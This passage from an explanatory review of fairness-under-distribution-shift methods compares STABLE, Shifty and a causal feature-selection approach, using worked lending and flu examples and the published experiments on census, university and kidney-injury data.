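over a range of group shares. This average has two parts: the variance of the overall rate as the group shares change, and the squared difference between its mean and t. The variance part limits the equal opportunity gap. For the invented lender, with rates of 90% and 60%, the overall rate is 90% − 30π, where π is group b's share of the repayers. If π is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the variance is 0.3²/12 = 0.0075. To bring it below 0.0001, the lender would have to reduce the gap from 30 points to about 3.5.

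The target level also discourages extreme levelling down. A classifier that accepts 20% of repayers in both groups satisfies equal opportunity but would miss a target of 75% by 55 points. In their experiments, Taturyan and colleagues set the target t to the average of the groups' true positive rates under an unconstrained model. For the invented lender, that average is 75%. A lender that reached this target in both groups would still refuse more repayers in group a than it would under the unconstrained model.

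Taturyan and colleagues argue that worst-case methods are too pessimistic when only group sizes change. They measured the difference between populations by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become less alike. If two groups start out equal in size and either could grow to 90% of the population, a worst-case method has to consider every population within a divergence of 0.37. That range includes the covariate shift in the two-band example, which has a divergence of only about 0.10. The method would therefore report a gap of at least 30 points, even though changes in group size alone would cause none.

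The narrower assumption avoids this pessimism by excluding the harmful shift. Guarantees that rely on it therefore don't rule out the 30-point gap in the two-band example, where the records of group 1's repayers change.

On the Adult census data, STABLE had no clear advantage under an equal opportunity constraint. All the methods were within half a percentage point of each other in accuracy, and their fairness gaps differed by no more than the variation between repeated runs. On COMPAS, STABLE gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than ordinary post-processing or Agarwal and colleagues' method.

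Taturyan and colleagues also trained models on census data from California and tested them in 11 other states with different racial compositions. Under a demographic parity constraint, STABLE's overall acceptance rate stayed closest to its target in all 11. The rates from ordinary post-processing and from Agarwal and colleagues' method fell below the target in states with larger white populations. STABLE's rate still varied somewhat, because the states differed in more than their racial composition. This supports using STABLE to keep an overall rate steady, but it is only indirect evidence about the equal opportunity gap.

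### A test that can refuse every model

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduces Shifty, an algorithm that returns a model only if it passes a fairness test and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The user states a tolerance for unfairness, a permitted chance of error, and how the population may change.

Shifty separates the protected attribute from the attribute whose shares change. For instance, a lender might want equal true positive rates across races in a population where the share of women will fall. The algorithm assumes that the joint distribution of records, outcomes and race within each sex stays the same.

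A change in the share of women can then create a gap in true positive rates between races. Suppose a classifier accepts 80% of the women who would repay and 80% of the men who would repay in group a. In group b, it accepts 90% of such women and 70% of such men. If half of each group's repayers are women, both groups have a true positive rate of 80%. If women's share of repayers falls to 20% in both groups, group b's rate drops to 74%, while group a's stays at 80%.

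Shifty splits the data in half so that a model can't pass the fairness test by overfitting to the test data. It uses one half to find a model that has low error and seems likely to pass. It runs the test on the other half, reweighting people to match the expected mix of women and men. Among people who repaid in the example, each woman gets a weight of 0.4 and each man a weight of 1.6.

The test is based on the largest gap that the data can't rule out. With 500 repayers from each group in the test half and a 5% chance of error, the confidence intervals are about 73.3% to 86.7% for group a and 67.5% to 80.5% for group b. The gap could therefore be as large as 19 points, so a lender that tolerates a gap of up to 15 points would get no model, although the true gap is 6. With 5,000 repayers from each group, the largest gap that the data can't rule out is about 10 points, and the model passes.

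If the lender doesn't know the new share of women, it can give a range. Shifty then searches that range for the mix that produces the worst result, and the model must pass even with that mix.

Giguere and colleagues simulated changes in two data sets.

| Data | Prediction | Protected attribute | Attribute that shifts | Known shift in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American census, 1994 | Income above $50,000 | Race | Sex | One sex falls from 32% to 15% |
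| Brazilian university | Grade average above 3.0 | Sex | Race | One race falls from 87% to 60%, another rises from 0.6% to 30% |

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* reports its main census experiments for demographic parity and a ratio version of it. In these experiments, Shifty's models exceeded the tolerance after the shift less than 5% of the time. Earlier methods often exceeded it, including some that had been fair before the shift. RFLearn, a competing method, exceeded the tolerance for demographic parity in every trial with a known shift, but by less than two percentage points on average. Shifty lost little accuracy but needed slightly more data than similar methods that ignore the shift.

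Giguere and colleagues report the results for true positive rates under the name "predictive equality." Their formula for it compares people with Y = 1, as equal opportunity does in Hardt and colleagues' definition, while their formula for "equal opportunity" compares people with Y = 0. On the census data, Shifty usually found a model that met the Y = 1 criterion with a tolerance of 2.5 points. On the university data, with a tolerance of 5 points, it often found none, but every other method produced unfair models more than 5% of the time.

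Giguere and colleagues attribute these refusals to the strict tolerances, but the size of the shift probably contributed. Only about 260 of the 43,303 students belonged to the race whose share grew from 0.6% to 30%, so each of them had to be counted roughly fifty times.

The evidence for the 5% limit is also imprecise because each setting had 25 trials. Even 25 trials without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 11%. Repeating the trials with different amounts of data makes the overall pattern more convincing.

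The researchers created all these shifts by resampling in a way that satisfied Shifty's assumption. If the women who apply in a new city have different records from the women in the old one, or if their share falls outside the stated range, the guarantee may fail. The confidence intervals also rely on an approximation that can be poor in small samples.

A lender could protect itself against more kinds of shift by choosing a different shifting attribute, such as the combination of group and income band in the two-band example. The covariate shift then changes only the shares of the four combinations, as Shifty assumes. If the lender's range allowed for only a fifth of group 1 having high incomes, Shifty would reject the original classifier because of its 30-point gap. With many features, however, the number of combinations would soon exceed the number of applicants.

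### Leaving out the features that a shift affects

Singh and colleagues rely on knowledge of what causes what. The user draws a causal diagram that includes a variable C for the place or time the data come from, with arrows from C to everything that may change directly. The method then looks for a set of features that satisfies two conditions:

- The probability of Y given the chosen features is the same in both populations.
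- The distribution of the chosen features given Y and A is the same in both populations. For equal opportunity, this has to hold only among people with Y = 1.

The condition on the probability of Y lets the lender use old data to learn to predict outcomes in the new population. The condition on the distribution of the features keeps the error rates the same. Neither condition limits the size of the shift, as long as the shift affects the variables through the arrows in the diagram.

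In the earlier flu example, the model determines who gets scarce tests or medical advice, and the protected attribute is age group (adult or child). Age and exposure to the virus affect the chance of flu, and flu raises body temperature, which some clinics measure less accurately than others.

Temperature violates the condition on predicting the outcome. A reading of 38°C is good evidence of flu if a clinician took it with a reliable thermometer, and weaker evidence if patients measured it badly at home. Patients with the same records can therefore have different chances of flu at different clinics. The method drops temperature and keeps exposure and age group, which satisfy both conditions.

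Singh and colleagues simulated 50 pairs of clinics with 2,000 people in each data set. At the largest shift, the share of people in the disadvantaged age group rose from about 50% to 94%. A model with all three features became much less accurate. A model that used only exposure and age stayed accurate, but it violated equalised odds more than the original did. Adding a fairness constraint during training with Agarwal and colleagues' method kept the violation low with little loss of accuracy.

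Adapting for accuracy alone probably increased unfairness because it removed a direct symptom of flu and made the model depend more on age. Suppose exposed children have an 80% chance of flu and other children 60%, while exposed adults have a 60% chance and other adults 20%. A model that selects everyone with a chance above 50% selects all the children. If half the adults are exposed, it selects only 75% of adults with flu, a gap of 25 percentage points. An accurate temperature reading could have identified many of the adults with flu that the model missed. Features that predict equally well in every population can still predict better for one group, so the lender also needs the fairness constraint.

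The method also lost accuracy when the clinics hardly differed. Temperature was still useful then, but the method guarded against a larger shift than the one that occurred.

To choose the features, the algorithm fits a model to every possible subset and ranks the subsets by error on the old data. It then works down the list to the first subset that satisfies both conditions according to the diagram, and trains a model on that subset with the fairness constraint. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, so Singh and colleagues suggest first removing features that don't help prediction. If no subset satisfies the conditions, the algorithm returns no solution. Singh and colleagues proved that, under some technical assumptions, any model it returns has the lowest worst-case error of any classifier that satisfies equal opportunity across all the populations the conditions allow.

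They also tested the method on predicting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in hospital patients. The data covered about 24,000 patients, and the protected attribute was sex. To create a shift, they removed half of the women from the training data, reducing the share of women from 40% to 25%. They also hid the result of a blood test for half of the target patients, as if doctors there ordered it less often, so the method left out that test.

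Adding the fairness constraint reduced the violation of equalised odds by 47%. The area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model finds ill patients without flagging many healthy ones, fell by 0.8%. This is a good trade, but all the patients came from one database, and the researchers had designed the shift to fit their assumptions. They also replaced missing test results with the average value, which they acknowledged may explain some of the differences between methods.

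The conditions exclude shifts in direct causes of the outcome. If one clinic's patients have more exposure to the virus, the people with flu there will have a different distribution of exposure, which violates the condition on error rates. Leaving exposure out doesn't help, because the remaining features can't account for the higher rate of flu. The two-band example has the same problem if income directly affects repayment. A model that uses income can't keep its error rates stable when group 1's incomes change, and one that ignores income can't predict the change in repayment, so the method would return no solution.

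A shift that changes several parts of the data at once is even less likely to meet the conditions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of Schrouff and colleagues' study, cites this method to illustrate the strong assumptions needed to make a model both robust and fair.

Because the lender can't test the condition for equalised odds without labels from the new population, a mistake in the diagram can go unnoticed. If the lender wrongly leaves out an arrow, for instance by assuming that incomes in the new city are the same, the algorithm may return a model whose error rates differ between groups there. Singh and colleagues therefore advise leaving out an arrow only with good evidence that the connection doesn't exist. An unnecessary arrow may make the algorithm discard useful features or return no model, but it won't produce a false guarantee.
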